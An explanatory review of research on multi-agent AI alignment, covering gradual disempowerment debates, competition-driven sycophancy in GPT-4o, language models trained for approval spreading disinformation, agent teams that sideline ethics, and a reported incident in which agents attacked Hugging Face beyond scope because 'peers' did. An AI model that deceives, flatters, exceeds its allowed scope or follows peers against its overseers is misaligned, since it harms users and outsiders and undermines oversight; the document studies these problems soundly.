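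A system might refuse unfair offers because doing so makes it harder to exploit. It could pick up this habit in training, by imitating people, or from an owner who wanted to look tough before the rival did. People already differ in what they consider a fair offer. In experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, which Torges cites, one player proposed how to divide some money and the other could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The average offer among Western students was usually 42% to 48% of the money, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%.

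Torges argues that it isn't safe to leave this problem to the systems as well, because training may already have fixed their ideas of fairness. Any rule for choosing between the two settlements would also favour one side, so the systems would have to bargain over the rule, and then over how to choose the rule. He thinks today's developers are better placed to solve the problem, since they can't yet tell which rule would favour them and can therefore agree more easily. They could train their systems to be compatible, or build one system together.

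Torges grants that many advanced systems might escape the regress by reasoning their way to a rule both sides can accept, though nothing guarantees this. If one side visibly commits first, the other usually does best by going along. But he also finds that developers in a close race are likely to settle their systems' features before they see what their rivals have chosen. His solution is therefore hardest to carry out in a race, when it would be most useful.

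### What happens when institutions no longer need people

Shulman's leaders face a danger they can see coming and want to avoid. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process in which no single step looks like a disaster. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people, and that AI will end that dependence. In their view, aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this, and nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

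Companies pay wages because they need workers. If AI does the same work more cheaply, wages disappear, and people have to live on what they own or on what others give them. In August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper and once led a team at Anthropic that tested models for misalignment, told Rob Wiblin that most people might be very comfortable at first, because almost everything gets cheaper. He said the trouble comes after the machine economy has doubled many times and land or energy becomes scarce. A family living on an acre of land would then be using resources that could run millions of digital minds, and the rest of society might come to see this as selfish.

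*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk. In the scenario it describes, people who lose their jobs can no longer afford what they need to survive. The remedy therefore depends more on how society introduces AI and supports people than on the design of any one system.

States have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Duvenaud thinks liberal democracy spread because countries with educated, free citizens had stronger economies and armies. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has much less reason to care what its citizens want. It may also have more reason to fear them. He expects that if 30% or 40% of the population had no work and could protest all day, governments would restrict protest, and countries that did so would have an advantage over those that didn't.

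The argument about culture is more speculative. Customs and beliefs that stopped people from working or having children used to die out with the groups that held them. Once machines do the work, a society could adopt ideas that are bad for people and still prosper. AI systems would also produce much of what people read and watch, and could pass ideas among themselves.

The three processes can reinforce one another. A state that needs its citizens less may do less to protect their savings, and people without money have less influence over politicians. AI could also give states more power to shape opinion, which would make it harder for people to organise against any of this.

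### Would people with loyal assistants let it happen?

Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that losing wages does not mean losing wealth. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the people who own the capital, and AI can invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. Davidson accepts that this could make a few people extremely rich and leave everyone else with little, but he doesn't see why those few would lose power too. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies number in the dozens. If alignment were solved, they could have truthful assistants to warn them, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement.

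He therefore thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve either misaligned AI or a concentration of power among people. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either.

Kulveit answered in the comments that this overstates how much control leaders have. In his view, the head of a large institution often serves it more than directs it. He expects institutions to align their AI systems with institutional interests, not with whoever is nominally in charge. If a government's systems served the state in general, officials could end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served one president personally, the country would be becoming a dictatorship, which its citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asked why the officials would not see this coming and change the systems' goals.

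Both sides drew on the history of the British monarchy. Kulveit noted that Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them, and Duvenaud asks how kings who once owned everything became figureheads. Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. On this reading, the monarchy's decline looks more like a violent takeover followed by sensible surrender. Duvenaud's other example, the English landowners who largely missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution, is a better fit for a gradual loss of power. But the landowners lost ground to other people, which is closer to what Davidson expects.

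Property rights are a weaker point in Davidson's reply. They depend on the state, and people who live entirely on their savings are much more exposed than people who can work, because without a job they may starve if they lose their pension fund. Duvenaud concedes that this is one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story, and that people might go on collecting a small share of the machine economy's income forever. He claims only that they would be very vulnerable.

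On culture, Davidson expects people's spending to keep AI-made ideas in check, because people who fall for harmful ones will visibly do badly and others won't copy them. Kulveit replied that culture also determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it shapes demand. Another commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that if groups that favour people paid for only 1% of all AI-generated material, that 1% could be as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it.

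Participants in the online discussion of the paper also debated whether keeping people in charge puts a team at a disadvantage. One imagined two teams of people and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of each week. Team B does the same, but insists that its people stay in charge. If the more powerful team always wins, A should win, and its people will no longer be in control. A critic replied that B's AI could do everything A's does and leave people to decide only what to do with the proceeds. On this view, B would be slowed down if people had to make each decision, but would lose almost nothing by letting them own the results.

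If the critic is right, alignment takes extra work only once, and a team that has done it can then compete on equal terms. If people must keep checking what their systems do, the extra work continues, and small differences in growth add up as they did in Christiano's example of the savers. The other side expected such checks to remain burdensome. Even a perfectly aligned system is risky to trust without strong evidence that it is aligned, and teams that don't wait for the evidence will move faster. An honest system might tell its owners that it could build a successor that would win the race but had only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the owners might accept. If they took the same gamble five times, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 59%.

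The critic also argued that keeping people alive would be cheap, since food for everyone costs about 1% of the world's output. Another participant answered that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would take about all of today's output. If the economy grew 100-fold and prices stayed the same, these figures would fall to 0.01% and 1%, and both would be affordable. But Duvenaud's scenario begins when the prices of land and energy change, and the cost then depends on how much people still own.

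Some of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argued that *corrigibility* would solve gradual disempowerment. A corrigible system is, roughly, one that helps people understand and correct it, so it would presumably point out that its owners were losing control. But a system corrigible to a ministry or a company would help that institution correct it, and the institution may not represent the people who are losing control.

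Kulveit and Davidson disagree even when they use the same definition of alignment. Kulveit offered a fairly ordinary one, on which an aligned system does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts among those wants without serious mistakes. He thought the convincing versions of his argument still held for systems aligned in this sense. Davidson accepted the definition and said that he would then be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI systems that seek power.

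Davidson's own attempt to strengthen the argument relies on a weaker assumption. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs and hundreds more that adapt their models for customers. None of the systems seeks power, but many flatter their users and play down long-term risks because customers prefer that. Truthful assistants are still on sale, but only a shrinking minority uses them, and everyone else dismisses the assistants' warnings as insults. This scenario undermines Shulman's argument in a way that alignment research can't easily fix, because honest advice only helps people who want it. The scenario threatens his conclusion less if a few heads of government keep honest advisers, whatever the public buys.

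*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including Kulveit's, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment could produce a political movement strong enough to stop that progress. Duvenaud expects such movements to win elections and then find that competition with other countries leaves them no workable way to slow automation. His answer holds only if competition between states influences governments more than voters do, which Shulman argues a few well-advised leaders could prevent.

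Duvenaud gives a 70% to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. This estimate does not assume that every system is aligned. In the future he considers most likely, people become partly disempowered and then fail at alignment, or lose control in a faster takeover. His forecast therefore gives no reason to neglect the problem of aligning single systems, and he thinks research on it is still badly underfunded.

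### When reliable advice arrives, and who can act on it

Shulman himself thought the more important coordination problems come earlier, among the people developing AI. The developers in the race models choose how much to spend on safety before anyone has a trustworthy adviser. The critic who discussed the two teams gave an example set at a similar stage, in which two developers are evenly matched and either may lead by up to three months. If one of them spends an extra month on alignment, its chance of finishing first falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If that month has a 50% chance of producing an aligned system, the chance that this developer finishes first with an aligned system is 1/6.

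If both developers spent the extra month and had the same odds of success, neither would fall behind, and the chance that the winner had an aligned system would be 1/2. A deal between them would therefore be very valuable. But they can't rely on an aligned system to broker it, because they need the extra month to build one. Weaker systems might help draft or monitor an agreement, and people can already warn of the danger.

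More warnings would not be enough in every race. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a loyal adviser would recommend a March release unless a contract or a penalty changed the payoffs. Governments can penalize companies, but no higher authority can penalize governments, so they would have to rely on inspections and threats of retaliation, or build a joint system that no single government could redirect. Davidson is optimistic because the same few governments would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish a broken promise later. That threat is weaker if one early breach could give a state a permanent lead.

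The number of parties matters most when a single defector can ruin the agreement. Suppose each party has a 95% chance of keeping the agreement, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is about 86% with three parties, 36% with 20 and less than 1% with 100. The forum essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* similarly concludes, after a long discussion, that humanity could probably survive if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent systems, but it does not extend this conclusion to larger numbers. One commenter added that each major participant would have superhuman advice against treating the contest as winner-takes-all.

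Limiting the number of parties makes agreement easier but leaves most people out of it. Shulman's argument relies on leaders wanting to stay alive. That self-interest may well stop them from destroying the world, but it gives them much less reason to share the proceeds with citizens whose work they no longer need. If a small group of governments used perfectly loyal AI to reach a stable bargain, those citizens could still end up dependent on the leaders' goodwill, as Duvenaud and Davidson both fear.

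## Does competition make individual AI systems less aligned?

A company's rivals can affect what its AI system learns to do, as well as when the company releases it. An incentive problem among companies then appears as a defect in one system, and anyone who examined only that system would blame its training.

### From revenue to behaviour

The bill-paying system left bad news out of its summaries because its training rewarded high ratings. The company used ratings because it earns money when customers stay and can't easily observe whether the system serves them well.

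A monopoly that trained on ratings could end up with the same system. But a company that is losing customers to a rival has more reason to weight ratings heavily in training, and less time to check what the system has learned.

*Performance Manipulation* (2026) models workers who compete for a prize and separates two causes of distorted effort. One is that the employer measures performance imperfectly. The other is the contest, which adds distortion by leading workers to move effort from creative work to mechanical work that raises the measured score. Better measurement would reduce the distortion from the first cause, and new contest rules could reduce the distortion from the second. If AI developers respond to incentives as these workers do, a system that has learned to please its raters is evidence of bad measurement, but it doesn't show how much distortion competition added.

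### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the last part of this chain, from measured approval to learned behaviour. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, they used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

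During training, a model wrote two messages about each item, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. A separate language model, GPT-4o mini, played all 20, with a different personal background for each. El and Zou used two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate the winning message and the reasoning behind it. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

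GPT-4o then checked the test messages for several kinds of harm. When El and Zou compared 100 of its verdicts with human judgements, 88 agreed. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained one exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
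| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election task and encouraged more unsafe behaviour on social media. Some of the false claims were small. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78.

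El and Zou call this trade of alignment for competitive success "Moloch's Bargain". Their abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to about 49. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method. For example, it lists Llama's 4.9% gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

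The results don't show a consistent relationship between success and misalignment. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half while its win rate hardly changed. Llama won more readers on social media while spreading less disinformation. The main comparisons are also with untrained models. Without a model trained on randomly chosen messages, it is hard to know how much of the change came from rewarding approval rather than from further training of any kind.

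Both messages in each training contest came from the same model, so a company with no competitors could have run the same procedure. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effects of training on approval. El and Zou did not test the plausible assumption that competition pushes companies towards such training.

### What a simulated audience can show

El and Zou checked whether the sales training also made the pitches more persuasive to people. Human participants compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred it 55.9% of the time, so the simulation predicted persuasiveness very well for this model and task.

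But the participants only read descriptions, so they never received a watch case and found that it wasn't silicone. Real customers can return goods, leave bad reviews or sue, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to punish invented claims. A simulated audience can show which messages win at first sight, but not whether lying would still work after a year of complaints.

The harms also depend on the choice of audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. The trained models won at least as convincingly overall. Misrepresentation still rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. A company therefore could not rely on one simulation to learn which harm its customers would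 reward.

Simulations that use language models as customers are a better guide to markets where AI systems do the buying. When a shopper's AI assistant reads the sales pitch, the real customer is also a language model.

Developers can also block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's service rejected the election task. They found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

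### What different markets reward

No direct replication seems to have appeared, but several later experiments put AI agents in simulated markets. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining agents and warned of the same risk when companies train agents to maximise financial returns. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

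*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* also reports an experiment in which agents drifted towards shorter and less accurate work. The experimenters gave them no stated reward or feedback and did not tell them how payment worked. A market can apparently favour worse systems just by selecting among them, even if nobody trains them towards the wrong goal.

Deception works best when buyers can't tell products apart. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), platforms with different sales styles tried to win over a user's AI agent. When they offered the same item and there was no reputation system, the platforms that exaggerated won 79.7% of the time.

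Market rules can affect how much AI sellers deceive buyers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compared markets that had only reputation scores with markets that also had warranties. Warranties cut deception to almost nothing when sellers faced higher fees or heavy debts. But in a price war, sellers deceived buyers about as much as without warranties. This is more direct evidence about competition than El and Zou's, because the other financial pressures did not weaken the warranties in the same way.

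Competition can also reward good behaviour. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten AI agents competed for karma, the approval points that users award on the discussion site Reddit. The three agents that chose harmful content least often took the top three places, and the two that chose it most often came last. For nine of the ten, harmful choices earned less karma on average than harmless ones. Training an agent to earn karma in this market would presumably make it less harmful. The same training method can therefore improve or damage a system, depending on whether the market penalises harm.

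*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes changing the penalties for dishonesty, which marketplace operators can do without modifying the AI systems themselves. The paper observes that earlier work on dishonest market agents either diagnosed the problem or edited the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version's responses were *sycophantic*, meaning too focused on pleasing users. They flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

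OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

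OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. But the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company relied on the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

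OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Across the two accounts, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests, and block launches over problems such as deception or bad personality traits, even when the metrics looked good.

The later parts of the chain are unusually clear in this case. OpenAI measured approval, rewarded it and got a more agreeable model. Its own guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, so the model had moved away from OpenAI's stated aims. A good sycophancy test would probably have prevented the release, and OpenAI could have added one without coordinating with its rivals.

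Competition's role here is an inference, since neither account mentions a rival. OpenAI presumably cares whether users like ChatGPT partly because they can leave for another product, but a company with no rivals might also have trusted a trial in which users seemed happy. Evidence that OpenAI hurried the update to match a competitor, or added the new signal because it was losing users, would make the case that competition contributed much stronger.

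### When rivals' biases cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can also protect a user from misaligned systems. In one version of their setup, several providers each deploy an AI model that gives advice. The user works out which model would help her most on average and consults only that one. Each provider cares about what she does, whether or not she chose its model.

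Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the user of taking action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U_i*(*a*, *y*) be its value to provider *i*. The theorem requires weights *w_i*, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every set of facts

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w_k* *U_k*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

In words, some weighted average of the providers' goals comes within ε of the user's goals, apart from a constant. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the *convex hull*. No single provider has to be close to the user. If *V* is what she could expect from a provider that shared her goals exactly, then in every Nash equilibrium she can expect at least

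*V* − 2ε.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models made by drug companies. Suppose 60% of her patients need drug A and 40% need drug B, but she can't tell who needs which. She values a correct prescription at 10 and a wrong one at 0. Each company shares this goal, but also gains 8 when she prescribes its own drug and loses 8 when she prescribes its rival's.

If company A were the only provider, it would do best to give no useful advice, because she would then prescribe A to everyone. If B were the only provider, it would recommend its drug to everyone who needs it and to two thirds of those who don't. Half the patients with that recommendation would really need B, so she would have no reason to refuse. The average results per patient are:

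| Prescriptions | Doctor | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A for everyone | 6 | 14 | −2 |
| Drug B for 80% of patients | 6 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| The right drug for everyone | 10 | 11.6 | 8.4 |

The companies' results always add up to twice the doctor's, because the gains and losses of 8 cancel out. If she gets less than 10, at least one company does worse than it would if everyone received the right drug. That company can switch to honest advice, and she will then choose its model. She therefore gets 10 in the only stable outcome, although neither company is aligned with her.

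The general proof follows the same steps. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the advice an aligned provider would give, so the weighted average of the providers' results can't be higher under that advice. This average follows the user's own results to within ε in each case, so she loses at most 2ε compared with that advice.

The providers do have to respond to one another. In a second example, a judge hears from two biased advisers, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, whose goals add up exactly to hers. If each plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the lawyer describes half of the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge then gets 5/3 on average when she could have had 2, because neither adviser has a reason to correct the other.

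### Where the guarantee fails

The theorem is weakest when all the providers share a bias. Suppose the two drug companies jointly own both drugs, so each gains 5 from a prescription of either drug. A few patients would do best with rest, which the doctor would value at 10, compared with 6 for a drug. Each company gets 10 if such a patient rests and 11 if the patient takes a drug, so neither will mention rest. The smallest possible ε is now 2.5, and the theorem guarantees only that the doctor's average loss won't exceed 5.

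Adding providers helps if their biases are independent, because random errors tend to average out. Even then, the guarantee may require many providers. With ten possible actions and ten possible sets of facts, the paper's formula requires 415 independent providers for at least a 95% chance that the error is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer might be enough in practice. When Collina and colleagues combined 100 versions of a language model, the best weighted average had about 50% less error than the best single version on ethical judgements and over 70% less on film ratings. But in the ethics test a language model also stood in for the human, so the test could not detect a bias that language models share and people don't.

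Competition may create shared biases. If every company trains on its users' immediate approval, every model will tend to flatter. The pursuit of revenue would then undermine the diversity that the theorem needs.

Collusion is a separate problem, which can arise even when ε is zero. In the original example, the companies could not gain by colluding, because their total payoff was highest when the doctor did best. Suppose instead that drug A is far more profitable, so that company A gains or loses 20 depending on the prescription, while company B gains or loses only 2. A weighted average of their payoffs, with weights of 1/11 and 10/11, still matches the doctor's payoff exactly. If every patient receives the right drug, A gets 14 and B gets 9.6. If the doctor prescribes drug A to everyone, A gets 26 and B gets 4, so B would prefer to give honest advice. But if A pays B 8 to keep quiet, A ends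 up with 18 and B with 12, which is better for both than honest advice. The doctor's payoff drops from 10 to 6. A Nash equilibrium does not rule out such a deal, because it excludes only the gains that a provider could make by changing its own advice.

The user must also be able to judge which model serves her best. The people who tried the GPT-4o update seemed to like it, and El and Zou's simulated customers saw only the pitch. A company competing for people who judge this way has less reason to give good advice than one competing for the doctor in the theorem, who knows how well each model would serve her patients.

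This assumption matters even more when users want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users. If providers can tailor their models to each user, every user can still do nearly as well as with an aligned provider, under a similar condition. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, there can be an equilibrium in which the models give users no useful information, and adding a single user can remove a guarantee that the others had. These results seem to favour personalised systems, but personalisation could also help a system learn how to flatter each person. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of its users sometimes made sycophancy worse.

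Finally, the theorem protects only the user, not other people affected by her decision, so it concerns alignment with a principal rather than social alignment. In the sales experiment, the user is the seller, and the person who buys the watch case is an outsider. If sellers want pitches that win customers by any means, competition among AI providers could give them more effective lies. A law that held sellers liable for false claims would change what they wanted from a model, and the same competition could then make the pitches more honest.

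## Do well-aligned systems stay aligned as a group?

The sales experiments suggest that training for approval can misalign an individual system, but a group can also fail even if each member does well when tested alone. *Collective alignment* is the degree to which a group of interacting AI systems, as a whole, does what its principals want. Hammond and colleagues name three ways such a group can fail. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when sellers jointly keep prices high.

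Miscoordination does not involve opposed incentives, as in the case of the driving models that blocked the emergency vehicle. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning agents with different people can't prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. This argument does not apply to a team of agents that all work for one company, so we can learn little about rivalry from experiments on such teams.

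### Teams that share a goal

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. Their main results are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Ten of their 12 tasks took place in a simulated consultancy, where agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another about a client's request until one of them wrote a proposal. Each request was based on a real case in which an American federal agency had taken action against a company. In one task, the client was a regional bank that wanted to grow. In the real case, the lender Countrywide Financial had grown through discriminatory lending.

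Language models graded each proposal for business value and for ethics. The business grade covered qualities like originality, practicality and savings. Shen and colleagues adapted the eight parts of the ethics grade, including discrimination, cruelty and personal freedom, from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They rescaled both grades from a 1 to 7 scale to a 0 to 1 scale. To make the comparison fairer, they gave the single agent a list of the team's roles and asked it to simulate the discussion before writing.

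In the other two tasks, a manager divided a software project among several programmers. One program recommended 50 news articles. Its business score rose with views and its ethics score fell with the share of misinformation, and these conflicted because false articles tended to attract more views. The other program decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The business score rose as costs fell, and the ethics score fell with each missed case. The researchers could calculate these scores by running the finished programs on new data.

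The table shows how far the teams' average scores were above or below the single agents' for Opus 4.1 and the later Opus 4.5.

| Task | Score | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Business | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Consultancy | Ethics | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News | Business | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| News | Ethics | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | Business | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Sepsis | Ethics | −0.15 | −0.01 |

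Part of the consultancy gap arose because single agents refused more requests, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics grade. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap for Opus 4.1 shrank from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale, so refusals explain only about a fifth of it. Crowdworkers also judged 74 proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out, giving the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. Their ratings reflect lay opinion rather than expertise in ethics or law.

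Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to how the teams divided their work. A single agent handled the whole problem and always considered the ethics. In a team, the agent that prepared financial projections or searched the web rarely did, because ethics wasn't part of its assigned task. Single agents mostly gave the news program fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while teams almost always relied on a language model's predictions alone.

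Agents that did raise concerns had little influence. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored these agents' emails and then stopped writing to them, so the proposal went ahead without them. In one run of the news task, a programmer devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference.

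These results do not hold for every model. Sonnet 4, another Claude model, showed similarly large gaps, but two OpenAI models did not. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format, which made its teams ineffective. Shen and colleagues claim only that a model can follow its developer's principles when it works alone and depart from them in a team.

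Whether that counts as misalignment depends on who the principal is. The consultancy's client asked for profit, and the teams' proposals served that request better than the single agents' did. But the teams' proposals departed from Anthropic's principles, which exist partly to protect people other than the client. A team may be more aligned with its client and less aligned with society. In the sepsis task, the same principal wanted both low costs and few missed cases, so a team that favoured low costs was putting one of its principal's wishes ahead of the other.

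### Who is responsible for the whole?

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for ways to close this gap, using the same kinds of tasks with five Claude models. Each software team had one manager and eight programmers, and in the basic version the programmers could not message one another.

They also gave the agents explicit targets that were impossible to meet at the same time. In the sepsis task, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases.

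A team running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single Mythos Preview agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

This makes the good results for Opus 4.5 less reassuring. That model had almost no gap in Shen and colleagues' sepsis task, but two of its successors had large gaps with a different team and different targets. A developer who tests a model alone, or in one kind of team, can't assume it will behave the same way in another kind of team.

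Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the social psychology term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had a language model read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. On average, a single agent caught 24 points more sepsis cases than a team. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points.

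The evidence is only suggestive, because the experimenters did not assign these behaviours at random. The model that read the transcripts could also see how each run had ended, though it had to support its judgements with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

It may seem odd that a team of nine agents tests the finished program less often than a single agent does. If a single agent tests it 95% of the time, nine agents deciding independently would each need to test it only about 28% of the time for at least one of them to do so equally often. A larger team should therefore find more problems unless its members become much less likely to test, or all skip testing on the same occasions, as copies of one model with similar instructions may well do.

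Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a group chat, several kinds of peer review, reviews focused on safety, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole. None of these consistently brought the teams back to the level of a single agent, although the chat helped the two most capable models somewhat in the sepsis task.

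In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document that set out the safety requirements for the whole system and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. This brought every model's team back to the single-agent level in the sepsis task. In the news task, it brought every team close to that level except Opus 4.6's, which was still 8 points behind. A similar arrangement, with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, worked best in the consultancy.

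The two parts seem to work differently. Appointing a safety lead made it more likely that someone would test and repair the program. The document had little effect on testing or repair but apparently made each programmer more cautious in its own part of the work. Srinivasan and colleagues also compared the teams with a single agent whose instructions stressed safety, so the mention of safety alone does not explain the result.

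An agent that stays within its assigned task is often doing what its principal wants. A programmer that rewrote colleagues' code whenever it disagreed with them would be hard to manage and could cause accidents. The safety lead role solves this problem by making the wider task part of one agent's job.

### Following the majority

Agents can also go wrong by copying one another. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, had groups of identical agents choose between two opinions. The agents took turns, and each saw what all the others currently supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described the chance that an agent would choose the first opinion:

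P = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]}.

Here *m* is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second, *h* is the model's own leaning and β is how strongly it responds to the others. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. For example, a model with β = 2 and a slight leaning towards the first opinion (*h* = 0.1) chooses that opinion about 60% of the time if the group is evenly split, but only 6% of the time if nine tenths of the group support the second.

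A group can get stuck with an opinion that its members would not have reached from an even start. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, this was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs. When De Marzo and colleagues temporarily added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, the majority switched sides on one question and did not switch back after the added agents left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles against its own default opinion, but that default may be wrong, in which case conformity could correct it.

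In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, investigated the attack. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes METR's description of it as a "misalignment incident" and the reasoning of one agent. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but also that the task was impossible and "peers doing it", and concluded that the agents should continue.

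This remark shows that the agent had the information it needed to stop, unlike the members of a team in which nobody tests the program or finds out about the harm. It does not show what the agent would have done alone, and its impossible task may have influenced it as much as its peers' example.

### Agents with interests of their own

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shared a resource but had no common goal. Four copies of a model each managed an electricity supply. An agent could store its own surplus, give some of it to a shared reserve, reduce its demand or draw on the reserve. Each agent was told to keep its own supply running and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but it was not asked to preserve the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

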